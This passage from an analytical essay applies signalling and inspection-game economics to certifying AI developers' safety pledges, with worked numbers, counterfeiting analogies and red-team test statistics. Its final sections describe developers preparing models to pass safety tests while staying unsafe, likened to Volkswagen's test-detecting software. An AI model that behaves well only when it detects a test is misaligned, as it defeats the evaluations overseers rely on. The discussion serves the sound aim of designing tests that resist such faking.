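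If forging loses money, the forging share a should be close to zero, so the test has few forgers to catch. Even a suspicious Birch with a lot to lose, which can tolerate an a·f of only 0.005, can then rely on the test without a near-perfect detection rate. But this holds only if Birch is confident about Alder's incentives. If Alder privately values the mark at 300, f can be at most 55/350, or about 0.16, and a test with f = 0.3 no longer deters Alder.

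A false mark may be worth more than a true one, so V in the deterrence condition should be the value of a false mark to a forger. If that value is 150, while a true mark is still worth 100, the limit on f falls from 0.37 to 0.275.

The penalty restores the difference in cost that Spence's model needs. Suppose s is 0.9 and f is 0.3. Everyone who fails pays the same penalty of 50, but a compliant developer expects to lose only 5 to it and a forger 35. A higher fee separates the two less well because every applicant pays it. Replacing the penalty with an extra fee of 30 would leave the limit on f almost unchanged, at 0.35, but compliant developers would need to pass 70% of the time instead of 60%.

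Without a penalty, the limit on f drops to k/V, or 0.05. A forger that passes one time in twenty needs twenty attempts on average, and at 5 each these cost as much as the prize of 100. If it passed more often, it could keep trying until it succeeded and make a profit on average.

### Valuable marks and heavy penalties

The table keeps k at 5 and c at 40 and varies the other two quantities.

| V | L | f at most | s at least | s − f at least |
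|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

When V rises to 1,000, honest developers have good reason to apply. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a developer that can comply expects to gain 855 by complying and only 260 by forging. But some developers can't comply. One may have finished the forbidden run before the scheme began, and another may have investors who would leave during a six-month delay. These developers choose between forging, worth 260, and nothing, so the mark's high value leads them to forge.

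Checking the compliance condition won't reveal this problem, because it always holds when the deterrence and participation conditions do. It adds information only when forging is profitable, and then it shows only that developers who have a choice will choose to be honest. A certifier that looked only at its reformed applicants might therefore think its scheme was very successful.

Spence's model has no test to improve, so when the prize grows, only a costlier signal can deter imitation. In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) calculates the cost needed to keep lower types from imitating higher ones. The cost of maintaining a boundary between two grades must equal the extra benefit of the higher grade multiplied by a factor he calls mimicry pressure, which reflects how much everyone above the boundary has to spend to keep out those just below it. If the prize grows tenfold, so does this cost. *How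 Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) finds that, under a standard form of costs, signalling wastes the same proportion of value however high the stakes are, so the total waste grows with the prize.

With a test, the certifier has other options. At V = 1,000, the certifier could reduce f, the rate at which forgers pass, to 0.05, though that may be very hard. It could instead raise the penalty, L, which would have to be about 420 to deter forgers who pass 30% of the time.

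A penalty can also be too heavy. With V = 100 and L = 500, forging is unprofitable even for someone who passes 84% of the time. But an honest developer that passes 85% of the time expects to lose 30 by applying, so it doesn't apply. If forgers stay away too, nobody applies, and Birch gets no information from the test. With a penalty of 50, the same honest developer would expect to gain 37.5.

A severe penalty deters honest developers less when the mark's value, V, is high than when it barely exceeds the cost of compliance. At V = 1,000 and L = 420, for example, an honest developer will apply even if it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing. In either case, the most useful improvement is a test that wrongly fails fewer honest developers, because the certifier can then raise the penalty without losing them.

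These calculations leave out anything a forger loses if it is exposed after passing. They also assume that developers know their own chances. A compliant developer that has never taken the test may underestimate s, and a forger may be overconfident about f.

### Lies of different sizes

Some claims can be exaggerated by a little or a lot. Alder might claim to have delayed by three months when it delayed by two, which would probably be easier to fake than a delay of a year.

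Economists have modelled this by assuming that a lie costs more the further it is from the truth. In Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg's *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (1989), someone who privately observes a result can spend resources to misreport it. A contract can remove the temptation by making each increase in the reported result add less to the reward than it costs to fake. If each extra month of claimed delay is worth 5 to Alder and costs 6 to fake, Alder has no reason to add a false month.

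Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) deals with a sender that always wants to seem better than it is. Senders exaggerate, and receivers expect this and discount what they hear. The exaggeration may deceive no one, but a sender that reported the truth would look worse than it was. Near the top of the scale, senders run out of room to exaggerate, so the best make the same claim as others that are merely good. If developers such as Alder and Birch reported their own safety scores, they might all claim the maximum.

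Coarser marks avoid some of this waste. Whitmeyer shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, certifying every level of quality exactly is inefficient, because merging the lowest levels into one free default label saves more in signalling costs than it loses in information. Birch needs even less detail. It only has to know whether Alder's delay is long enough to justify its own, so a single pass mark in the right place may be all it can use.

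### Signals that come without a test

Much of what AI developers show each other has never been certified. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts anything a company visibly does as a possible signal of good conduct, including ethical principles, agreements to accept audits, scores on fairness tests and even things it leaves out. A signal's meaning depends on how reliably it accompanies good conduct, not on its wording.

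Rosenstock points out that ethical principles can be an honest statement by the employees who wrote them and still be useless for predicting what the company will do. The employees may lack the power to carry them out. Companies can also mislead without lying, by publicising a good score and leaving out a bad one, or by publishing commercial claims in academic channels, where readers expect disinterested information. Once a reward depends on a measure, companies try to score well on it, so Birch would be unwise to trust a signal merely because it was reliable before anyone relied on it.

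Being hard to fake can protect a signal, and so can being burdensome to send. Gazelles leap into the air when they see a predator, and a gazelle that isn't agile can't leap well. Poisonous frogs, by contrast, rely on bright colours, which harmless frogs can and do copy. A burden can deter cheats even when faking is possible, provided honest senders can bear it. Rosenstock notes that a signal that imposes little burden may require no change in behaviour, while a very burdensome one may be incompatible with surviving in a competitive industry.

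In an earlier model, published in 2018, Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor studied players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who could apologise after a defection to indicate that they meant to cooperate in future. Some apologised insincerely. Cooperation could still evolve if apologies were costly enough or hard enough to fake, and more of one made up for less of the other. Cooperation also required enough repeated dealings between the same players, and some players who were already willing to accept apologies. AI developers that expect one decisive race don't clearly meet either requirement.

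Under the deterrence condition, with V = 100 and L = 50, k must rise by 15 to offset a rise of 0.1 in f. With V = 1,000 and the same L, k must rise by 105, so compensating for an easily fooled test takes much more expense when the mark is valuable. The trade-off is this simple only if the expense falls on forgers alone. An expense that every applicant bears also raises c, and it may drive away the honest applicants first.

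### Developers' pledges as costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The four kinds come from research on how states convince each other of their intentions.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Whether it depends on keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: a sender pays only if it breaks the promise |
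| Sunk cost | At once | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, often repeatedly | No |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes: later conduct can win some of it back |

CSET's examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (a sunk cost), continuing verification of AI systems (an instalment cost) and investment in interpretable models (a reducible cost). These examples show what each kind of cost might look like, but not that any of them would stop a developer from cheating.

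In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine that question for a state, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk and instalment costs work badly, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted and so will pay at least as much as a restrained one. The earlier numbers show the same problem. If a certifier passed everyone, a compliant developer would gain 100 − 40 = 60 and a forger 100 − 5 = 95. A sunk cost of 70 would drive out the compliant developer and leave the forger in. Between companies, a cheat doesn't necessarily have more to gain from being trusted, since an honest developer that feared a catastrophe might value its rival's restraint more than a cheat valued a lead.

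Anthropic made a real sacrifice in April 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, though it published a 244-page report on the model. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release and offered it to selected technology partners instead. Anthropic presumably gave up some sales, which is a sunk cost for the months already past and an instalment cost for as long as the restriction lasts. This gave rivals good evidence that Anthropic would restrict a dangerous product. It was much weaker evidence that Anthropic was slowing its research, because a developer racing in private could also withhold a model from customers while using it internally.

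Government testing comes closer to an instalment cost. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) said it had agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, test its models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Each round presumably takes staff time and exposes some private information. But the agreement is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more costly. A rival could still learn something from such an agreement if it found out promptly when a developer withdrew.

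Most developers' promises to pause or to admit evaluators are tied-hands signals, because a developer that breaks one loses some of its reputation with customers, employees and governments. Patell and Guest favour such penalties in principle, since they fall only on those who break their word, but doubt that they are large enough. A state with an overwhelming lead might no longer care much about its reputation. Its leaders or their aims may also have changed since it made the promise, and companies change leaders too.

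A company can also rewrite its own promise. Anthropic's original duty to pause looked like a case of tied hands until the company dropped it in February 2026, evidently willing to accept whatever criticism followed. A pledge that a company can revise at will gives a rival some protection against secret violations but very little against open revision. The evaluator pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 have the same weakness until evaluators have started work and someone other than the company can object to their removal.

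None of these pledges includes a reducible cost large enough to matter, such as a deposit that the company would forfeit if it cheated. Patell and Guest suggest something similar for states, which could place assets in escrow (held by a neutral party) and recover them by honouring a commitment. Alder and Birch could each put down a deposit and lose it if they failed the test. This would create the penalty L without relying on customer outrage or a court fine, though an honest developer that failed by mistake would lose its deposit too. For a mark worth 1,000 and a test that passed 30% of forgers, the deposit would have to be about 420. If Alder thought a false mark could win it a lead worth more than the whole company, it might not have enough to deposit.

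## Why some forgery persists, and how forging cost must keep up with the mark's value

The deterrence condition takes the test's false pass rate as given. But somebody has to pay for the test, and it is worth less to them when fewer applicants cheat. If nobody forged certificates, nobody would have a reason to check them, and forging would become worthwhile again.

### Paying to check

Suppose a careless certifier gives a certificate to anyone who applies, so Birch has to catch forgers itself. When Alder shows its certificate, Birch can either trust it and wait, or first spend m on its own check, perhaps by buying satellite images of Alder's data centres. Assume a check always reveals the truth. If it exposes a forgery, Birch races and Alder loses L. If Birch skips the check, a forger gains V.

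If Birch checks a share x of certificates, a forger expects to gain (1 − x)·V − x·L − k. This comes to zero when

x = (V − k)/(V + L).

With V = 100, L = 50 and k = 5, as before, x is about 63%. If Birch checks a smaller share of certificates than that, every non-compliant developer will forge one. If it checks a larger share, none will.

Birch's own choice depends on u, the share of certificates that are false. A check saves Birch d each time it exposes a forgery, so checking is worthwhile when u is above m/d. With d = 9 and m = 0.45, that is 5%. (If g = 1, Birch needs to be 90% sure of Alder before it waits, so it will still act on an unchecked certificate as long as u is below 10%.)

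If there are no forgeries, Birch stops checking, and a forger can gain 95. Forgeries then increase until they exceed 5% of certificates. Birch responds by checking every certificate, so each forger loses 55. The forgers stop, and soon Birch stops checking again. The only stable outcome is for Birch to check 63% of certificates at random while 5% of all certificates are false. If half of all developers comply, about one non-compliant developer in 19 is forging. The 5% describes Birch's uncertainty about Alder, whose private gain from forging might be slightly above or below the break-even point. Alder wouldn't actually choose at random.

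The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Certificates that Birch checks | Certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 5% |
| Penalty L rises from 50 to 500 | 16% | 5% |
| Value V rises from 100 to 1,000 | 95% | 5% |
| Checking cost m falls from 0.45 to 0.09 | 63% | 1% |

A heavier penalty doesn't make forgery rarer here, because Birch responds by checking less. The same number of developers forge, and more of them succeed. Only Birch's own costs and losses affect how common forgery is. Cheaper checks make forgery rarer, and so does a larger d, which gives Birch more reason to check.

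Birch can tolerate 5%, but each certificate is then worth 0.5 to Birch on average, instead of the 1 it would be worth if all of them were true.

Birch could do better by committing itself to checking two certificates in three, whatever it expected to find. A forger would then lose 5 on average, so nobody would forge. But after a year without a forgery, Birch would still be spending 0.45 on each check and would be tempted to stop. It could remove much of the temptation by contracting an outside inspector to make a fixed number of random checks and paying in advance.

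The scheme fails altogether if a check costs Birch more than 0.9, which is the most a check can be worth to it with these payoffs. Birch can then protect itself only by ignoring certificates, and it has to ignore 95% of them before forging stops being profitable. At that rate, Alder won't spend 40 to earn an honest certificate that has a one-in-twenty chance of influencing Birch.

### Blushes and secret handshakes

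People face the same problem when they choose whom to trust. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) argues that a blush may embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank's model explains why people might have tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive, such as keeping a promise that leaves them worse off.

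Other people have to look closely to tell who blushes, and this limits how far honesty can spread. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two cheats get 2 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If a cooperator can give up 0.4 to examine the candidates and find another cooperator, it ends up with 2.6. If it takes whoever comes along, it gets 3 times the share of cooperators in the population, so scrutiny is worthwhile only while that share is below about 87%. Below that level, cooperators find each other and cheats have to deal with cheats, so cooperation spreads. Once the share rises above 87%, cooperators stop looking and cheats do better than cooperators. About 13% of the population will therefore go on cheating, which is the 0.4 given up for scrutiny divided by the 3 gained from finding a cooperator.

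Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) considers a signal that, unlike a blush, is easy to fake. He calls it a secret handshake, and giving it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. In a population stuck in a bad outcome, such as everyone racing, a few mutants appear that can give the handshake and recognise it. They hold back with each other and race against everyone else, so they do as well as the others against outsiders and better among themselves. In a coordination game, the handshake can lead the whole population out of the bad outcome. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the improvement is only temporary. A mimic that gives the handshake and then races gets 4 against a sincere mutant, while another sincere mutant would get 3, so mimics take over. Robson finds that cooperation seems inevitable in the end if the game is repeated.

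If both developers are in a trust dilemma, a mark that is very easy to forge might be enough. The forging cost protects Birch in case Alder sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A public certificate also doesn't get the handshake's temporary success, because a mimic can read the requirements the day the scheme opens.

### Counterfeit banknotes

The best-developed theory of forging cost and value concerns money. In the model in *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015), counterfeiters decide whether to enter the business and how good to make their notes, and better notes cost more to make. Everyone else decides how closely to check a note before accepting it. If a counterfeiter doubles a note's quality, the receiver must double their effort to have the same chance of spotting the fake.

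Counterfeiters keep entering until the expected takings from a batch just cover its production cost and the expected legal penalty. Receivers play what Quercioli and Smith call a hot potato game, in which someone who accepts a fake loses money only if the next person spots it. Each receiver therefore has more reason to check carefully when others check more carefully.

Quercioli and Smith give a worked example with no police, a legal penalty of 10 and two notes per batch. Its formulas produce these figures.

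| Face value | Spent on quality per batch | Chance that a receiver spots a fake | Share of notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 16% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 1.3 | 63% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 12 | 89% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 124 | 93% | 0.8% |

Nobody forges notes worth 5 or less, since the proceeds wouldn't cover the penalty even if every note in a batch passed. As the face value rises, counterfeiters spend more on quality, but receivers increase their checking effort even faster and catch a larger share of the fakes. The forging cost keeps up with the value because closer inspection forces counterfeiters to spend more.

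Fakes are most common among notes of middling value and rare among the least and most valuable ones. A receiver checks more carefully until further effort would cost more than it saves. With a very valuable note, even a small chance of a fake justifies a lot of effort, just as a larger d lowered the share of false certificates that Birch would tolerate. But rarer fakes don't necessarily mean smaller losses. In this example, fakes are about one-sixth as common among notes of 1,000 as among notes of 100, yet the average value of undetected fakes is about 0.5 per note in both cases.

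The evidence that counterfeiting rates rise with a note's value is better than the evidence that they fall again at the highest values. Between 1990 and 2007, the public and the banks found about 2 counterfeit $1 notes a year for every million in circulation, 71 for the $10 note and 81 for the $100 note. The American rate does not fall at the top of the range, so Quercioli and Smith rely on the euro, where the rate for the 500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the 200. This is a single denomination, and people may handle it differently for other reasons.

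Their prediction about quality has firmer support. They cite a finding that 73.6% of the fake $100 notes that reached the public were of a high-quality type, compared with 19.2% of fake $50 notes and less than 3% of all others. The best counterfeit on record was a $100 note, which they attribute to North Korea and say banks can't detect. So anyone designing a mark on which a great deal depends should plan for forgers with a state's resources rather than for the average forger.

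Forging can also become cheaper while the mark stays the same. Scanners and colour printers spread among American counterfeiters in the mid-1990s. The authorities seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it reached the public from 1970 to 1985, but only about 20% from 2000 to 2007. Canada made forging harder in the 1970s by printing its notes in several colours, which anyone could see at a glance but few counterfeiters could reproduce. Discoveries of counterfeit notes fell by 93% to 99%, depending on the denomination, though the effect was temporary.

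In Quercioli and Smith's model, a heavier legal penalty makes counterfeiting rarer, which it doesn't do in the simple inspection game, though it makes people check less in both. In the simple game, Birch's checks all take the same effort, so the forgery rate that makes one worthwhile stays at 5% whatever the penalty. Receivers of banknotes can look a little or a lot, and the first glance takes much less effort than the last minute of study. When a heavier penalty lets them stop at a glance, fewer fakes are enough to make that glance worthwhile. Birch probably has some easy checks as well as demanding ones, so a heavier penalty should deter at least some forgery.

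Birch also has a better reason to check than a shopkeeper, because it can't pass a bad certificate on to someone else. But the theory depends on receivers checking harder whenever the stakes rise. A certifier would lose that protection if it designed its test when the certificate was worth 15 and kept using it when the certificate was worth 1,000.

### False environmental claims

Models of green and ethical labelling also find fraud in the middle of the range, but for a different reason. In *On Fraud and Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Arguedas and Blanco, 2014), each firm produces either responsibly or conventionally. A conventional firm can admit what it is or falsely claim to be responsible. A responsible firm can say that it is responsible or pay for a certificate. Consumers can't check any claim, but they understand the firms' incentives.

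If the expected fine for a false claim is larger than the extra cost of responsible production, nobody lies, so consumers believe uncertified claims and nobody needs a certificate. If the expected fine is smaller, consumers assume that every uncertified claim is false, so firms have no reason to lie and responsible ones have to buy certificates. In the basic model, fraud occurs only when the expected fine equals the extra cost and consumers partly believe uncertified claims. Arguedas and Blanco say that their results also hold for a range of fines if consumers are unsure how large the fine is.

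A complete absence of forgery could therefore mean either that Alder doesn't dare to lie or that Birch has started ignoring Alder's certificates. Checking whether Birch ever changes its plans because of a certificate will show which.

Arguedas and Blanco also find that social welfare rises with the fine, partly because high fines save the cost of certification. Alder and Birch might also do without certificates if a court could impose a large enough penalty for a false statement about a training run. But the expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, which is low for a secret run, so the court would still need a source of evidence.

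In the model, certificates are always true by assumption, so it doesn't show whether certificates themselves attract forgers. But when honest, false and certified claims coexist, customers are so wary of uncertified claims that the premium they pay for a certificate exceeds its cost. That premium would also reward anyone who could forge a certificate.

### How much a mark can carry

Birch can change what a mark is worth, because it decides how to respond to one. Financial traders have a similar defence. Li, Rocheteau and Weill (2012), in *Liquidity and the Threat of Fraudulent Assets*, study a market in which people trade directly with each other and use assets as payment or collateral. Anyone can produce a fraudulent asset at some cost. This threat limits how much of each asset people can trade, and the limit depends on the cost of the fraud, how often people trade and the asset's price.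 A genuine asset that is easy to fake is therefore less useful to its honest owner.

For a certificate, the deterrence condition gives the bound when solved for V:

V ≤ (k + (1 − f)·L)/f.

With k = 5, L = 50 and a test that passes 30% of forgers, the limit is about 133. If each week of Birch's waiting is worth 10 to Alder, Birch can safely promise up to 13 weeks in return for one certificate. If Birch promises 20 weeks, the certificate is worth 200 to Alder, and Alder can expect to gain by forging it, although neither the test nor the penalty has changed. A test that passes only 5% of forgers would raise the limit to 1,050.

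Blockchains have a harsher version of this bound. A blockchain is a shared ledger, such as Bitcoin's, which many computers maintain without a central authority. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent entries, so the ledger is secure only if an attack costs more than it gains. Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, combines this requirement with the fact that the computers' owners compete until their earnings only just cover their costs, and concludes that the system's running costs must be large compared with the gain from one successful attack. An attacker needs the computing power only during the attack, but honest participants have to pay for it all the time, and the bill grows in proportion to the value at stake. (The bound is looser if an attack would destroy the value of the whole system, but then users bear the risk of a collapse.) Law, reputation and collateral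 scale better, because a credible threat can deter many attacks without being carried out. For Alder and Birch, this favours a returnable deposit over a procedure that is expensive for every applicant every time.

### One theft, many signatures

A counterfeiter has to print every note and find someone to take it. Quercioli and Smith assume that counterfeiters limit their output because each attempt to pass a note risks discovery. Digital signatures have no such limit. Hardware attestation relies on a secret key inside a chip. Extracting the key may be expensive, but a thief who has it can sign any number of false statements, each identical in form to a true one, at almost no further cost.

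If the one-off cost is K and the number of uses is n, each forgery costs K/n. If every forged mark passes and each is worth V, the thief profits once n·V exceeds K. For example, if K is 1,000 and V is 100, the thief breaks even on the tenth use and profits from the eleventh.

| Uses of the key | Cost per forgery | Thief's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | −900 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 9,000 |
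| 1,000 | 1 | 99,000 |

A chip maker could truthfully advertise that stealing a key costs ten times as much as a mark is worth, but Birch would still be unsafe if Alder needed twenty marks, because one stolen key could forge them all. The same applies to an official who will sign anything after one bribe.

Birch can restore the bound by limiting n, most simply by capping the number of marks it accepts from any one key. With a cap of nine, a thief spends 1,000 to gain 900. Birch has to do the counting, because a counter inside the chip is useless once the key has been extracted. If Alder deals with several rivals, those rivals also need a shared record, or Alder could show nine false marks to each of them.

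An expiry date can limit a key's uses in much the same way. If Alder has to produce one mark a week, a key that expires after nine weeks can sign nine of them. But the date limits the total only if the number of marks per week is also limited.

Developers can also use separate keys for different agreements. A thief compares K with the total value of everything the key can sign, so a key that covers both a routine report and a six-month pause is more attractive than one that covers only the report. If K is 1,000 and ten agreements worth 500 each share a key, a thief spends 1,000 to gain 5,000. If each agreement has its own key, each theft still costs 1,000 but gains only 500.

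All these limits assume that later thefts cost as much as the first, but they often cost less. Suppose Alder spends 1,000 working out how to extract a key from one chip, and can then repeat the attack on other chips of the same model for 20 each. With a ceiling of nine uses per key, the cost per forgery falls towards 20/9, or about 2, as Alder attacks more chips. So Birch should base its ceiling on the cost of stealing one more key. It also needs a way to stop trusting a whole chip model when somebody finds an attack that works on every chip of that model.

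Random checks can also limit n. If each use of the stolen key carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure makes the key worthless, the thief gets nine successful uses on average, worth 900, which is again less than the key cost. A check that misses 90% of forgeries would do little to deter a single cheap forgery, but it can be enough to deter the theft of an expensive key that needs many uses to pay for itself. Limiting n doesn't help if one false mark is worth more than K, as it might be if a single signature could win the forger a decisive lead.

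Splitting a large stake into smaller ones can help even where there is no key to steal. Suppose a single certificate covers Birch's entire ten-week wait, which is worth 1,000 to Alder. With k = 5, L = 50 and a test that passes 30% of forgers, Alder can expect to gain 260 by forging. If Birch instead waits one week at a time and requires a new certificate each week, each certificate is worth 100 and Alder loses an average of 10 per forgery attempt. For an honest developer that passes 90% of the time and loses only the week in question when it fails, the expected gain would fall slightly, from 855 to 810, before any extra fees. But that developer has about a 65% chance of failing at least one of the ten tests, so splitting the stake works badly if a single failure ends the agreement.

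The calculation for forgers assumes that the results of the weekly tests are independent. Suppose instead that Alder has one trick with a 30% chance of fooling the test, and that if it works once, it will work every week. Alder tries it once and continues only if it succeeds. Its expected gain is then about 247, nearly as much as under the single certificate. Ten weekly tests deter Alder only if they differ enough that it needs a new trick for each.

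## How accurate a safety test can be when the applicant prepares for it

The earlier calculations assumed a test that passes 30% of forgers. A real certifier would have to find its own test's false pass rate, f. For an AI model, the certifier can calculate the part of f that comes from luck. The rest depends on how well the developer has prepared, which is much harder to know.

Suppose Alder and Birch agree that neither will use a new model until it has passed a safety test. The certifier sends the model n prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, and the model passes if it gives none. Let h, the harm rate, be the probability that the model answers a test prompt harmfully. It answers one prompt safely with probability 1 − h, two with probability (1 − h)², and all of them with probability

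(1 − h)ⁿ.

If the model is unsafe, this is f before anyone has cheated.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to eight published test suites. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts in one of the suites, StrongREJECT. The certifier would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5% and 4,603 to bring it below 1%, but the largest of the eight suites has 2,100.

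| Harm rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 | Passes 10,000 | Passes 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − h)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for h gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 520 clean answers the limit is about 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of giving 520 clean answers. The probability that Alder's model is under the limit also depends on what Birch believed before the test, so Birch can't assume it is 95%.

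So existing suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Kaur assumes the rates and doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare. Few developers publish enough to check these assumptions.

### Passing the honest developer

A compliant developer's model will probably also give a harmful answer occasionally. Suppose its harm rate is 1 in 2,000, half that of the unsafe model. The unsafe model would pass a test of 2,995 prompts 5% of the time, but the safer one would pass only 22% of the time. With 4,602 prompts, a clean result is strong evidence, multiplying Birch's odds that the model is the safer one by ten, but the safer model would fail 90% of the time.

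The certifier can fix this by allowing some harmful answers and asking many more questions. With about 25,500 prompts and a limit of 17 harmful answers, the test would pass about 90% of the safer models and 5% of the unsafe ones. If a penalty already deters most forgers, a much shorter test may be enough. With the costs and penalty used earlier, the test could pass up to 37% of unsafe models, provided it passed at least 60% of the safer ones. A test of 1,010 prompts with no harmful answers allowed would just meet both limits.

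Testers can also ask better questions instead of more of them. Kaur gives the example of an expert attack that elicits harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A model passes if it withstands the attack, so f is 0.1 and s is 0.9. Withstanding one such attack gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers from the ordinary test above. But if the attack also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, s would fall to 0.15 and a pass would be very weak evidence of safety. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that an attack is a good test unless the attacker has also tried it on models that ought to withstand it.

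These percentages are illustrative. To measure f, a certifier must try the attack on a model it knows to be unsafe and count how often the attack exposes it. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the answers as independent, with the same chance of harm each time. But test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt safely will probably handle its near-copies safely too. A standard approximate correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. If m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 313 prompts count as about 92 independent ones. The model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 91% of the time instead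 of 73%.

The same problem arises with expert attacks. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the result of the last, has run only one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different expert.

Counting the wrong thing can also make a result look more informative than it is. Kaur points out that when Anthropic tested its older model Claude 2, it found harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, a figure that would be closer to what users experience.

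The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared two popular suites with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because the suites imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. But a clean result on one kind of prompt doesn't put an upper limit on the harm rate for another unless there is some reason to think the two rates are linked.

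### Preparing for the test

A developer that wants to forge a pass only needs to make its model behave well in the test.

Let b be the probability that Alder's preparation works, in which case its unsafe model gives no harmful answers however long the test is. If the preparation fails, the model behaves as it would in use. The false pass rate is then

f = b + (1 − b)·(1 − h)ⁿ.

With b = 0.3, h = 0.001 and n = 2,995, f is about 34%, compared with 5% from luck alone. Even a million prompts would only reduce f to 30%, because extra prompts protect Birch against luck, but all of them fail if the trick works.

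Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product built to recognise its test. Their software used cues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official emissions test, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Volkswagen admitted this in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software had no test to detect. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed each time.

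### The best test against a faker

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use emissions testing as their main example and ask how a certifier should design a test when it knows that applicants can fake what the test measures. Each applicant has a true quality, which is 0 or more if it complies and negative if it doesn't. For a car, this is its permitted emissions minus its real ones. The certifier announces the test, and the applicant secretly decides whether to present a quality other than its true one. The test measures the quality presented. A receiver such as Birch sees the result and approves or rejects the applicant. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant.

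Faking costs more the further the presented quality is from the true one. The main result also relies on the assumption that one large upward fake costs no more than two smaller ones covering the same distance. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's example, true quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, and faking an improvement of z costs γ·z/(1 + z), where γ measures how hard faking is.

Suppose γ is 2 and the test approves anyone who shows a quality of 0. An applicant whose true quality is −0.5 can fake the difference for 0.67 and gain 1 from approval, so it does. Every other non-compliant applicant above −1 also finds faking worthwhile. The best test sets the bar at 1, even though the receiver cares only whether quality is above 0. No non-compliant applicant can fake a quality of 1 for less than approval is worth, but a compliant applicant at 0.5 can do so for 0.67, and does. This test sorts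 applicants perfectly, but only if some compliant applicants exaggerate their quality. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test requires it.

The table shows how the best test changes as faking gets easier.

| Difficulty of faking (γ) | Bar | Compliant applicants approved | Approved just below 0 | Approved at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
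| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% |

At γ = 1.3, even a bar at the top of the scale is too low to prevent faking. An applicant just below 0 could fake a quality of 2 at a cost of 0.87 and gain 1 from certain approval, a profit of 0.13. The best test removes this incentive by approving that applicant 13% of the time without any faking. At γ = 1, even the worst applicants would lose nothing by faking the top quality if approval were certain. The test makes this less attractive by failing one compliant applicant in five. If faking costs nothing, every applicant can look the same and the test is useless.

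A certifier could also set its bar above the true requirement. If Birch needs Alder's model to have a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, the certifier might insist on evidence of 1 in 3,000. But the certifier must know how hard it is to fake the evidence, and it will set the bar too low if Alder has found an easier method. The raised bar also burdens honest applicants. At γ = 2, the effort of reaching it uses up the whole value of approval for an applicant that only just complies, so even a small fee would deter that applicant. The theory treats quality as fixed, but in practice the applicant might make its model safer than the agreement requires instead of exaggerating.

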